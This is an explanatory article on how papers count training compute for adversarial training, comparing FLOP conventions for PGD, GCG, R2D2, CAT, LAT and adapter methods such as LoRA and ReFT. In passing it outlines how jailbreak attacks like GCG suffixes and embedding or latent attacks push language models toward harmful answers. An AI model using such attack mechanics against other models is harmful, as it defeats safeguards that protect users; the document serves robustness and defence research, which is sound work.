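# Counting the training compute of adversarial training: FLOP conventions and fair comparison between methods

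## What is counted when adversarial training is given a compute figure?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool by deliberately creating inputs that cause mistakes and training the model to handle them correctly. For example, a neural network that labels photographs almost perfectly can still mislabel one when someone slightly shifts its pixel values in the right pattern. A language model may answer a request it would normally refuse when someone adds an odd-looking string to the end. Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to language models.

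Searching for adversarial inputs often takes more computation than learning from them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary iteration. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly two-thirds of the computation in a language-model method with an eight-step search to the search itself. Papers that propose a less compute-intensive method therefore tend to estimate how much arithmetic it needs, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs). These estimates depend on counting conventions, and two papers can apply different conventions to the same method.

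### The objective and one training step

The usual formulation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats the problem as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer and $f_\theta$ is the model, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the output departs from $y$. The alteration $\delta$ must come from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$; in the image experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss most on each example, given the current weights.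 The outer part chooses weights that make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it step by step. The inner attack starts from some alteration, often a random one. The model computes its output for the altered input, which is a forward pass, and the output determines the loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and yields a gradient: for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common inner attack, moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the allowed set, PGD brings it back:

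$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L)\big)$$

Bartoldson and colleagues repeat the attack step ten times, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 and the model's weights held fixed. The number of repetitions, $k$, determines much of the compute.

In the outer update that follows, the model runs forward on the finished example, and in many methods on the unaltered one too. A full backward pass then computes the gradient for the weights, and the optimiser changes them to reduce the loss. The next batch needs a new search, since an alteration that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new ones. The backward pass in the search yields only the input's gradient and takes about as much compute as a forward pass, while the full backward pass in the outer update takes about twice as much.

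The search is more complicated for language models because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be moved by 8/255. One solution is to search over tokens directly. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends a suffix to the prompt, uses one gradient to shortlist replacements for the suffix's tokens, and tries many candidates with forward passes. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains a model on a stored pool of GCG attacks and keeps refreshing the pool.

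The alternative is to leave the text unchanged and apply PGD to the numbers that represent it inside the model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*). Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the hidden states between layers; *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this at four layers at once. In both papers, the attack minimises the loss on a particular harmful answer, whereas the formula above maximises the loss on the right one. Each PGD step still needs a forward pass and a backward pass.

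Some methods do not search for attacks inside the training step. In each round of training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attack 200 examples, add them to a pool, and then train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. This makes it much less clear how much compute "one step" takes.

### From a matrix to 2ND

A FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) Nearly all the FLOPs in a language model come from multiplying matrices of weights by vectors, so a tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show the rule:

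$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} w_{11}&w_{12}&w_{13}\\ w_{21}&w_{22}&w_{23}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer has six weights. Each weight multiplies one input, which makes six multiplications, and each product joins a running total for its output, which makes six additions. That is twelve FLOPs, or two per weight. (A total that starts from the first product instead of from zero saves one addition per output. With 4,096 inputs this is one operation in 8,192, and everyone ignores it.)

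A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2ND$ FLOPs for a forward pass over $D$ tokens, because every token passes through the same weights and each weight takes about two operations. Papers usually credit this rule to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and newer technical reports such as *CWM* (2025) derive the same two operations per weight. For an eight-billion-parameter model and one 512-token example, the rule gives $2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 512$, or about $8.2\times10^{12}$ FLOPs.

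Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, a multiply-add, which halves their figures. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes this to hardware that performs the pair as one fused instruction. Some software profilers, the tools that count operations as a program runs, report the pair as one FLOP for the same reason, while the speeds on GPU data sheets usually count it as two. Kaplan and colleagues call their total "add-multiply operations", although it already includes the factor of two. Either convention gives the same ratio between two methods in the same paper, but figures compared across papers may be off by a factor of two.

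The rule also omits a cost of attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another. This cost involves no weights and grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give it as a separate term, and for a model of standard shape its ratio to the $2N$ term is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. At 512 tokens and a width of 4,096, the ratio is about 1%, so omitting the attention term makes little difference. At 100,000 tokens and the same width, the attention term would be about twice the $2N$ term.

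Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding table from $N$ because their scaling laws come out cleaner without it. This hardly affects the FLOP count, since looking up a token's embedding takes almost no arithmetic. But they also exclude the output layer, which does require arithmetic to turn the last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts the resulting undercount at roughly 10% for the larger models it examines and 90% for the smallest. The undercount is mostly absent in the classification experiments of Howe and colleagues and He and colleagues, who replace that layer with a small classification head.

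The rule of two FLOPs per weight fails for image classifiers, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the image. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels over 64 channels, applied to a 32 × 32 image, has 36,864 weights and uses each of them 1,024 times. It needs about 75 million FLOPs, but counting two per weight would give only 74 thousand. Epoch AI recommends counting two FLOPs per connection in such cases. Bartoldson and colleagues avoid the issue by measuring the total with a profiler and expressing it in forward passes.

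### Dense-equivalent FLOPs

Many implementations quantise the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, or freeze it and train a small added module, an adapter such as LoRA or ReFT. Xhonneux et al. did both, with 4-bit weights and LoRA. For such cases, He et al. report "dense-equivalent" FLOPs, calculated by putting the dense parameter count into the formula whatever the implementation does. A 4-bit model and a 16-bit model with the same number of parameters then have the same forward-pass FLOPs.

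He et al. run their inner attack on a pruned copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from the MLP blocks (the layers that transform each token separately). Those blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters, so the copy has about five-sixths of the original count. Using this smaller count in the compute estimate is reasonable because the remaining neurons form an ordinary dense network. Setting scattered weights to zero would not justify a lower count, because the matrices would keep the same shape.

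The convention makes figures comparable across hardware. Anyone who knows the model, the number of tokens and the number of passes can recompute a dense-equivalent figure without knowing which GPUs were used. GPU-hours are much harder to interpret. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU-hours on a cluster that mixed V100 and A100 processors, which run at quite different speeds.

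A FLOP count leaves out the main practical benefits of quantisation and adapters, which are lower memory use and sometimes faster arithmetic. Training fewer parameters also does not always reduce the count. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues estimate that CAT, which trains an adapter of 0.56% of the model's size, needs slightly more FLOPs per example than LAT, which trains every weight.

The term "dense-equivalent" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. In these models a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the active parameters are far fewer than the total. With 100 billion parameters in total and 10 billion active, a forward pass takes about 20 billion FLOPs per token by the active count and 200 billion by the total. The active count reflects the arithmetic actually performed, but a literal reading of "dense-equivalent" would select the total. The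 language models compared here, from Pythia to Llama and Qwen, are all dense, so the two counts are the same, but a paper that uses a mixture-of-experts model has to state which count it reports.

### The cost of what?

Even once the operations are settled, a compute figure can cover one attack step, one training example including its whole attack, a training run, or a training run plus any attack search done outside the training steps. The last two are equal for a method that attacks within every step, but they can differ greatly for a method with a stored pool. Howe and colleagues report the most inclusive of the four, adding search to training ($C_{adv} = C_{train} + C_{search}$), and often express it as a share of the model's pretraining compute.

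Besides FLOPs, papers count passes, GPU-hours, seconds per update and petaflop-days (one is $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOPs). The table compares R2D2 with methods that use continuous attacks. CAPO is a variant of CAT with a different loss and no separate data for preserving usefulness. The ratio per attack step and the whole-run ratio between R2D2 and CAT follow from the published pass counts.

| Quantity | R2D2 | Continuous method | Ratio | Source |
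|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack step | 514 | 2 (CAT, CAPO) | 257 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Passes per attacked example | 2,570 | 20 (CAT, CAPO) | 128.5 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Passes per run | 165,632,000 | 552,960 (CAPO) | 299.5 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Passes per run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 (CAT) | 708 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 (CAT, CAPO) | 490 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
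| Passes per run, relative to refusal training | 6,558 | 9 (LAT with embedding attacks) | 729 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| GPU-hours per run | not given | not given | about 36 | Sheshadri and colleagues |

Each of these ratios is correct for some comparison. The first is twice the second because R2D2 takes five attack steps per example and CAT takes ten. CAT's run uses less compute than CAPO's largely because CAT attacks only 8 examples per batch, while CAPO attacks 64. A pass is also a rough unit, since forward passes and full backward passes count equally.

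The total for a run depends on settings that papers sometimes describe differently. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 iterations with 32 examples attacked in each, or 64,000 attacks. *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with 8 attacks updated per step, in a run of 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That makes 4,000 attacks (a sixteenth of 64,000) if 8 is the total across all the GPUs, or 32,000 (half) if it is the number per GPU.

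Changing the unit used to measure training can even change whether larger or smaller models look more efficient. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more FLOPs.

Even when the unit is fixed, the compute ratio between two methods can depend on the model. He et al. compare R2D2 with LAT on movie-review classification, measuring both in dense-equivalent FLOPs per 512-token training example. On Llama-3.1-8B, R2D2 uses $3750.4\times10^{12}$ and LAT $167.0\times10^{12}$, a ratio of about 22. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures are $331.2\times10^{12}$ and $66.4\times10^{12}$, a ratio of about 5.

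Model size cannot explain this change, because both compute figures are proportional to $N$, which cancels in their ratio. Dividing each figure by the nominal parameter count and by 512 tokens shows that the change comes from R2D2. LAT uses about 41 FLOPs per parameter per token on the larger model and 43 on the smaller, while R2D2 uses about 916 on one and 216 on the other. R2D2's figure includes the compute used to find attacks outside the training steps, which He and colleagues spread over the training examples, so the ratio depends on how much searching was done and how many examples were used for training.

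## Why does a full backward pass cost two forward passes and an input gradient only one?

One paper can report 50% more compute than another for the same attack on the same model, with the same number of steps, if it counts the backward pass in each attack step as 4ND FLOPs and the other counts it as 2ND. Both counts come from the same algebra, which a single layer is enough to show.

### Three products in one layer

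Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, $Y = XW$. Here $X$ has one row per token and one column per input, and $W$ has one row per input and one column per output. In the backward pass, the layer above supplies $dY$, the gradient of the loss for every number in $Y$. Two further gradients follow from it:

$$dX = dY\,W^{\top}, \qquad dW = X^{\top}\,dY$$

The activation gradient $dX$ is the gradient for the layer's inputs. Raising input $i$ of one token changes all of that token's outputs in proportion to the weights in row $i$, so the input's gradient is a sum over those outputs. Raising one weight changes the same output for every token, so each entry of the weight gradient $dW$ is a sum over tokens. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling large-model training, gives the same two formulas with the weights on the left.

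All three products take the same number of FLOPs, because every combination of a token, an input and an output adds one multiplication and one addition to each product. With 512 tokens, 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, there are about 8.6 billion combinations, so each product takes about 17.2 billion FLOPs. The layer's other work is tiny by comparison. For example, an activation function on the output handles about 2.1 million numbers, or one for every 8,192 FLOPs in a product.

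Of the two backward products, the layer below needs only $dX$ to begin its own backward pass, because this layer's $dX$ is that layer's $dY$. Only the optimiser uses $dW$, after the backward pass is over.

*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan et al., 2024) uses this difference to speed up training. When a large model's layers are spread over several GPUs, each GPU sits idle while it waits for results from another. The method passes $dX$ on as soon as it is ready and computes $dW$ during the idle time. This raised throughput by up to 23% over a standard schedule with a similar memory limit, and the training losses matched bit for bit.

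An attack like PGD changes the input while the weights stay fixed, so it can skip the $dW$ product in every layer. It still needs $dX$ in every layer between the loss and the input.

### The rules for a whole model

The parameter count $N$ is roughly the total size of all such matrices, so adding up the layers gives 2ND FLOPs for each kind of product. The other rules are sums of these costs.

| Computation | Products per layer | Rule | One 4,096 × 4,096 layer, 512 tokens | Eight-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens |
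|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 | 2ND | 17.2 billion | 8.2 trillion |
| Input-gradient pass | 1 | 2ND | 17.2 billion | 8.2 trillion |
| Full backward pass | 2 | 4ND | 34.4 billion | 16.4 trillion |
| One PGD step (forward and input gradient) | 2 | 4ND | 34.4 billion | 16.4 trillion |
| Ordinary training (forward and full backward) | 3 | 6ND | 51.5 billion | 24.6 trillion |

The last rule is the familiar one from Kaplan and colleagues, who estimate training compute at 6N FLOPs per token because the backward pass takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. They were estimating compute for ordinary training, so they had no reason to consider a backward pass without weight gradients.

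One PGD step therefore takes two-thirds of the compute of an ordinary training pass over the same tokens. Eight steps on the eight-billion-parameter model take about 131 trillion FLOPs per 512-token example. If every backward pass took 4ND FLOPs, the total would be about 197 trillion.

The same reasoning applies to the convolutional layers of image classifiers. The 2ND formula doesn't hold for them, but their backward pass still computes one gradient for the inputs and one for the weights, each taking about as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

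### Stopping part of the way down

Since LAT alters hidden states partway through the network, the backward pass in its attack can stop there. He and colleagues scale the input-gradient pass by the share of layers it crosses:

$$C_{\text{input gradient}} \approx 2ND\cdot\frac{L-l-1}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $l$ is the layer whose output the attack alters, counting from zero. In a 32-layer model, an attack at layer 7 leaves 24 layers above it, so the backward pass takes 1.5ND. An attack at layer 15 leaves 16 layers, so it takes ND. An attack on the token embeddings is below layer 0, so the backward pass goes through every layer and takes the full 2ND. If a method attacks several layers at once, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, the lowest one determines the compute.

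He and colleagues shorten only the backward pass, and still count a complete forward pass of 2ND for each PGD step. A program could shorten the forward pass too, because neither the text nor the weights change during the search, so the layers below the attack produce the same hidden states at every step. After storing those states once, the program could start each later forward pass just above layer $l$. For the attack at layer 15, each later step would then take 2ND instead of 3ND.

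### When training departs from 2:1

Even in ordinary training, the backward pass doesn't always take twice the compute of the forward pass. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla examined the ratio in a 2021 analysis for Epoch AI, first by counting operations and then by running small networks under a profiler. They conclude that it can lie anywhere from 1:1 to 3:1, and that deep networks trained with large batches come close to 2:1. Their formula is:

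$$\frac{\text{backward}}{\text{forward}} = \frac{F_1 + 2F_{\text{rest}} + U}{F_1 + F_{\text{rest}}}$$

$F_1$ is the forward compute of the first layer, $F_{\text{rest}}$ is the forward compute of all the other layers, and $U$ is the compute of updating the weights, which Hobbhahn and Sevilla count as part of the backward pass.

The first layer counts only once in the numerator because its inputs are the training data. Training doesn't change the data, so this layer needs only $dW$, not $dX$. *An Efficient Training Algorithm for Models with Block-wise Sparsity* (2025) shows the same thing in an exact count for a network with two layers of weights. Per example, the leading terms are two FLOPs for each weight in the first layer and four for each weight in the second.

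The weight update adds significant compute only when batches are small. Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight, which takes two FLOPs per weight for the whole batch. In a linear layer, the forward pass also takes two FLOPs per weight, but for each example. The update therefore adds the equivalent of a full forward pass to the backward pass when the batch has one example, and a hundredth of a forward pass when it has 100.

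Hobbhahn and Sevilla built two networks to show the extremes of the ratio of backward to forward FLOPs. One takes an image as input and has more than 99.9% of its weights in the first layer. Its ratio approached 1:1 as the batches grew. The other takes a single number as input and has about 99% of its weights in later layers. Its ratio reached 3:1 with small batches and approached 2:1 with large ones. In their convolutional network, the compute for the weight update was negligible at every batch size because each weight is used in so many operations per image. Standard image classifiers deviated somewhat from 2:1, which Hobbhahn and Sevilla attribute to undercounting by the profiler.

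Language models are normally trained with Adam, whose update takes about 18 FLOPs per weight by Hobbhahn and Sevilla's count. Forward and backward passes over one 512-token example take about 3,072 FLOPs per weight, so the update would add only 0.6% even if the batch held just that example.

The 1:1 ratio for the first layer is easy to confuse with the 1:1 ratio for an attack. Training keeps the first layer's $dW$ and drops its $dX$, whereas an attack on an image keeps $dX$ and drops $dW$. In a network of $L$ equal layers, the attack's backward pass therefore has $L$ products and the training one has $2L-1$. With two layers the attack needs two-thirds as much backward compute as training, and with fifty it needs just over half. (In a language model with trainable embeddings the first layer is no exception, because training needs $dX$ there to reach the embeddings.)

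### What the rules leave out

The forward rule omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. This part multiplies activations by other activations, so each omitted product requires two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient of each factor. Both yield activation gradients, so the omission affects only that half of the backward pass, and an attack can't skip either product.

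Qi and colleagues give the resulting formulas for one transformer layer, with $s$ tokens in each text, $b$ texts and a width of $h$:

$$\text{forward: } sbh(24h+4s) \qquad \text{input gradient: } sbh(24h+8s) \qquad \text{weight gradient: } sbh(24h)$$

At 512 tokens and a width of 4,096, the input gradient takes 2% more compute than the forward pass, which is small enough to ignore. At 100,000 tokens it takes 80% more, and the weight gradients make up only a tenth of the full backward pass. For an attack on a very long text, skipping the weight gradients would therefore save little, and counting an input gradient as one forward pass would greatly underestimate its compute.

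The attention term in these formulas is twice the one Kaplan and colleagues use, because it counts every pair of tokens. Counting only the pairs in which a token attends to itself or an earlier token gives about half as much. With that smaller term, the weight gradients at 100,000 tokens would make up a sixth of the backward pass instead of a tenth.

Kaplan and colleagues leave the output layer out of $N$. In a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 and their 50,257-token vocabulary, this layer adds about 3% to the forward pass. Every backward pass starts at the output layer, however early it stops, so the omission causes a larger relative error in the partial-depth rule. For an attack at layer 15 of that model, the output layer accounts for about 6% of the backward pass. Counting the output layer in $N$ includes its compute in the plain 2ND rule, but the partial-depth rule would then wrongly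 scale that compute down with the rest.

Embeddings matter less to the FLOP count, since a continuous attack stops its backward pass at the token vectors and does not multiply by the embedding table. GCG is an exception, because it multiplies the gradient at each suffix position by the whole embedding table to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed there.

The rules also assume that the program stores the results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. To save memory, some programs discard these results and recompute them later. Qi and colleagues cite an overhead of around 20% for GPipe, a training system that does this.

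### The dispute over the price of an attack's gradient

Bartoldson et al. count the backward pass of a PGD step as about one forward pass, because the attack needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights. He et al. use the same count for language models, provided that "no parameter gradients are accumulated".

A measurement by Bartoldson and colleagues also supports this. They ran PyTorch's FLOP counter on their training loop and found that an iteration takes 27 times the compute of a forward pass. By their breakdown, everything outside the ten attack steps takes the equivalent of seven forward passes. That leaves 20 for the attack, or two per step, one forward and one backward. If each attack gradient took as much compute as two forward passes, the total would have been 37.

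Three other papers count more FLOPs. Howe and colleagues record how many forward and backward passes each round of adversarial training uses, then count 2ND for every forward pass and 4ND for every backward pass, whether in the search or in training. They take both numbers from Kaplan and colleagues. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute of attacks on safety-trained language models. It counts a backward pass as twice a forward pass, citing Hobbhahn's work.

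These sources support a 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute for training but not for an attack, since half of the backward compute they count goes into weight gradients, which an attack doesn't use. The simpler convention is easier to apply because it requires only a tally of passes, not knowledge of what each backward pass was for.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest count, three forward passes for the gradient in each GCG step. The paper measures how much compute an attacker needs to get a harmful answer from a model. Two of the three passes come from the 2:1 ratio, again with a citation to Hobbhahn and Sevilla. The third covers GCG's additional work with tokens, such as computing gradients across the whole vocabulary and shortlisting replacements. Ehghaghi and colleagues call the choice conservative, meaning that they would rather overstate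 the compute of gradient-based attacks than understate it.

A rough calculation suggests that the third forward pass is far more compute than the additional work requires. Suppose the model has eight billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the top of the range they give. Multiplying the gradients for a 20-token suffix by the embedding table takes about 25 billion FLOPs. A forward pass over 100 tokens, a typical length in their optimisation, takes 1.6 trillion, about 65 times as many. Shortlisting takes even less compute than the multiplication because it only involves comparing about three million numbers.

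The overcount hardly affects their totals, however, because each GCG step also runs a forward pass on each of 128 candidate suffixes. Their formula gives 131 forward passes per step for the search. It has no separate term for the forward pass that must come before the gradient, so adding that pass and counting the gradient as one forward pass would give 130.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that varying the compute counted for the gradient from two to four forward passes changes the total for a GCG step by 1% for large models and 5% for a model with half a billion parameters. The 5% figure doesn't fit their formula, under which the change is at most 0.8% for a model of any size. If the formula is right, their results depend even less on this choice than they report.

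The other two papers are similar, since GCG is the only gradient-based attack among the three in Howe and colleagues' experiments and the five in Boreiko and colleagues'. A PGD attack has no candidate passes, so the backward pass makes up a larger share of its compute. Counting that pass as 4ND instead of 2ND raises each step from 4ND to 6ND. The convention therefore matters most for the continuous methods, CAT and LAT.

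For comparing methods at ordinary text lengths, 2ND is the better count for an input gradient because it measures the arithmetic the attack requires. A count of what a particular run used should also include the weight gradients if the program computed them anyway.

### What the software computes

In PyTorch, trainable weights normally have a setting called `requires_grad` turned on. The simplest way to get a gradient is to call `backward()` on the loss, which by default computes gradients for all the weights with this setting on. An attack written this way therefore computes every $dW$ product at every step, and its backward pass takes 4ND FLOPs.

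It can also cause errors. As PyTorch's *Add `inputs` argument to `autograd.backward()` (#46855)* explains, `backward()` adds its results to the gradients already stored with the weights. Unless the program clears the attack's weight gradients after the attack, they will be included in the outer update.

The function `autograd.grad` returns gradients only for the tensors that the caller names, but for a long time it could compute the weight gradient even when the caller asked only for the input gradient. PyTorch's *Autograd graphtask trim unnecessary edges (#82544)* explains that if a weight in a matrix multiplication had `requires_grad` on, the library always computed its gradient and then discarded it if it wasn't needed. The change passes the caller's request to the individual operations so that they can skip the unwanted product.

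In the benchmark, that change avoided computing the discarded products and cut the time to calculate second derivatives on a network with six hidden layers from 55.7 to 29.4 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.9 times. When an ordinary backward pass for training followed, the total fell from 81.2 to 54.9 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.5 times. A PGD step also includes a forward pass, which the change doesn't affect, so going from 6ND to 4ND would make the step at most 1.5 times as fast if time were proportional to FLOPs.

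This history complicates the condition that He and colleagues attach to their 2ND estimate. On an older version of PyTorch, a program could call `autograd.grad` and accumulate no parameter gradients, yet still perform the arithmetic of a full backward pass. The program saves compute only if it doesn't calculate the weight gradients.

The partial-depth rule depends on the software in the same way. If a latent attack calls plain `backward()` while the lower layers are trainable, the backward pass continues past the attacked layer to the bottom of the network. It can stop early if the call names the alteration as the only tensor whose gradient is needed. According to PyTorch's documentation, `backward()` does slightly more than strictly necessary when the named tensor is itself the result of an earlier operation, because it also runs that operation's backward function.

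Ordinary training can waste compute in the opposite way, by computing a gradient with respect to the training data that it never uses. PyTorch's *Propagate requires_grad to autodiff subgraphs (#71666)* reports that the library's compiler sometimes did this. The first layer's backward-to-forward ratio would then have been 2:1 instead of the 1:1 that Hobbhahn and Sevilla derive.

In JAX, the `argnums` setting of `jax.grad` selects by position which arguments get gradients, and JAX's documentation gives the first argument as the default. Many programs put the weights first and the data second, so an attack on the data needs `argnums=1`, which selects the second position. JAX then treats the weights as constants and computes no $dW$ products.

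PyTorch users can get the same effect by switching `requires_grad` off for the weights before the attack's forward pass and on again before the outer update. The switch has to come before the forward pass because that is when PyTorch records which tensors need gradients. With the setting off, even a plain `backward()` call skips the weight gradients, in both old and new versions of PyTorch. Programs that train only an adapter usually keep the original weights frozen throughout, so they avoid most of the wasted arithmetic without special handling in the attack.

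## What does it cost to train a small adapter inside a frozen network?

Training an adapter reduces the number of trainable weights far more than it reduces compute. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments of He et al., the LoRA adapter for CAT has 0.56% as many parameters as the model, but a forward and backward pass to train it still takes about two-thirds of the FLOPs of ordinary training. Most of the arithmetic remains because backpropagation has to go through the frozen layers to reach the adapter.

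### LoRA: 4ND instead of 6ND

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the most common kind of adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$Y = XW + XAB$$

$A$ has one row per input and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and one column per output. (The full formula also scales the added term by a constant.) With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank $r$ of 16, the two matrices together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

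The backward pass through this layer computes three gradients:

$$dX = dY\,W^{\top} + (dY\,B^{\top})A^{\top}, \qquad dA = X^{\top}(dY\,B^{\top}), \qquad dB = (XA)^{\top}dY$$

The first term of $dX$ is the same large product as in ordinary training. Backpropagation still has to compute it when $W$ is frozen, because the layer below has its own adapter to train. Freezing $W$ removes only its weight gradient, $X^{\top}dY$, so LoRA keeps two of the three large products.

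The thin matrices add little. Each takes part in one forward product and two backward ones, which makes six FLOPs per adapter weight per token. With $n$ adapter weights in the whole model, the total is

$$C_{\text{LoRA}} \approx (4N + 6n)D$$

For the example layer and 512 tokens, the large products take 34.4 billion FLOPs and the adapter takes 0.4 billion, compared with 51.5 billion for ordinary training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the same result, that LoRA uses slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOPs of full fine-tuning per pass.

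The brackets in $dA$ matter because multiplying $X^{\top}$ by $dY$ first would compute the weight gradient that LoRA is supposed to avoid. The usual implementation applies $A$ and $B$ one after the other, so automatic differentiation follows the order that needs fewer FLOPs.

Putting adapters on fewer matrices doesn't necessarily save much compute either. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which lowers $n$, but the gradient must still be backpropagated through every layer above the lowest adapter.

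LoRA adds FLOPs to a whole training pass only if the adapter has more than a third as many weights as the model. The adapter's n weights add 6n FLOPs per token, while freezing the model's N weights saves 2N. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the adapter would need a rank above 682 to add FLOPs overall. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) states that LoRA adds FLOPs in training, "contrary to popular belief", which is true of the forward pass but not of training as a whole at or below that rank.

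The two-thirds ratio also assumes fairly short texts. Qi and colleagues' layer formulas imply that LoRA would save only about 7% at 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, because attention then takes most of the compute.

### ReFT: stopping at the edited layer

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, can take less than 4ND because its adapter can sit at a single layer. It edits the hidden states between layers and leaves the weight matrices alone. He and colleagues use the main version from *ReFT* (2024), which replaces a hidden state $h$ with

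$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Ph + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ define $r$ directions in the space of hidden states. $Rh$ is the current position of the state $h$ along those directions, and $Ph + b$ is a new position that the adapter computes from $h$. The edit replaces the current position with the new one and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Training changes only $R$, $P$ and $b$. With the rank of 64 that He and colleagues use and a width of 4,096, these contain 524,352 numbers, which is consistent with the 0.0066% of the model that they report.

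Nothing below the edit is trainable, so the backward pass can stop there. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues place the edit at layer 8 of 32, counting from zero, which leaves 23 layers above it. By the partial-depth rule, one forward and backward pass takes

$$2ND + \tfrac{23}{32}\cdot 2ND \approx 3.44ND$$

The edit's own arithmetic adds about 0.01%.

This saving depends on the adapter's position, not its type. *ReFT* allows edits at several layers, and an edit at layer 0 would bring the total to 3.94ND. LoRA adapters placed only above layer 8 would need about as much compute as He and colleagues' ReFT adapter.

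Placing the adapter in a later layer saves more compute. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, He and colleagues edit layer 18, and the total falls to 2.94ND. But they found on Pythia-1.4B that GCG attacks succeed much more often when the edit is in a very late layer, so the positions that need the least compute make poor defences.

A timing experiment in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) supports the partial-depth count. Ko trained Llama-2-7B with PaCA, which updates selected columns of the existing weight matrices and adds no modules. Training columns in every layer took just over six hours. With roughly the same number of trainable weights, training columns only in the upper three-quarters of the layers took 87% as long, and only in the upper half took 71% as long. The FLOP count predicts 87.5% and 75%. However, training in only the upper half raised the model's score on MMLU,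 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to just 47.1, while training in every layer raised it to 52.0.

### Trainable share and compute share

The table compares one pass over a 512-token example on a model with eight billion parameters. The trainable shares come from He and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The FLOP counts exclude the adapters' own arithmetic, which is 0.8% of the total for LoRA.

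| Computation | Rule | FLOPs | Compute relative to full training | Trainable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 2ND | 8.2 trillion | 33% | none |
| ReFT at layer 8 of 32 | 3.44ND | 14.1 trillion | 57% | 0.0066% |
| LoRA in every layer | 4ND | 16.4 trillion | 67% | 0.56% |
| Full training | 6ND | 24.6 trillion | 100% | 100% |

ReFT trains 84 times fewer weights than LoRA but needs only 14% less compute. Even an adapter in the last layer would need the forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of full training, so no adapter of this kind can take less than that.

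In adversarial training, the relative saving is even smaller, because the inner attack computes no weight gradients even in full training. With ten PGD steps on the embeddings, followed by an update on a clean and an altered copy of the example, switching from full training to LoRA lowers the total from 52ND to 48ND, or by 8%.

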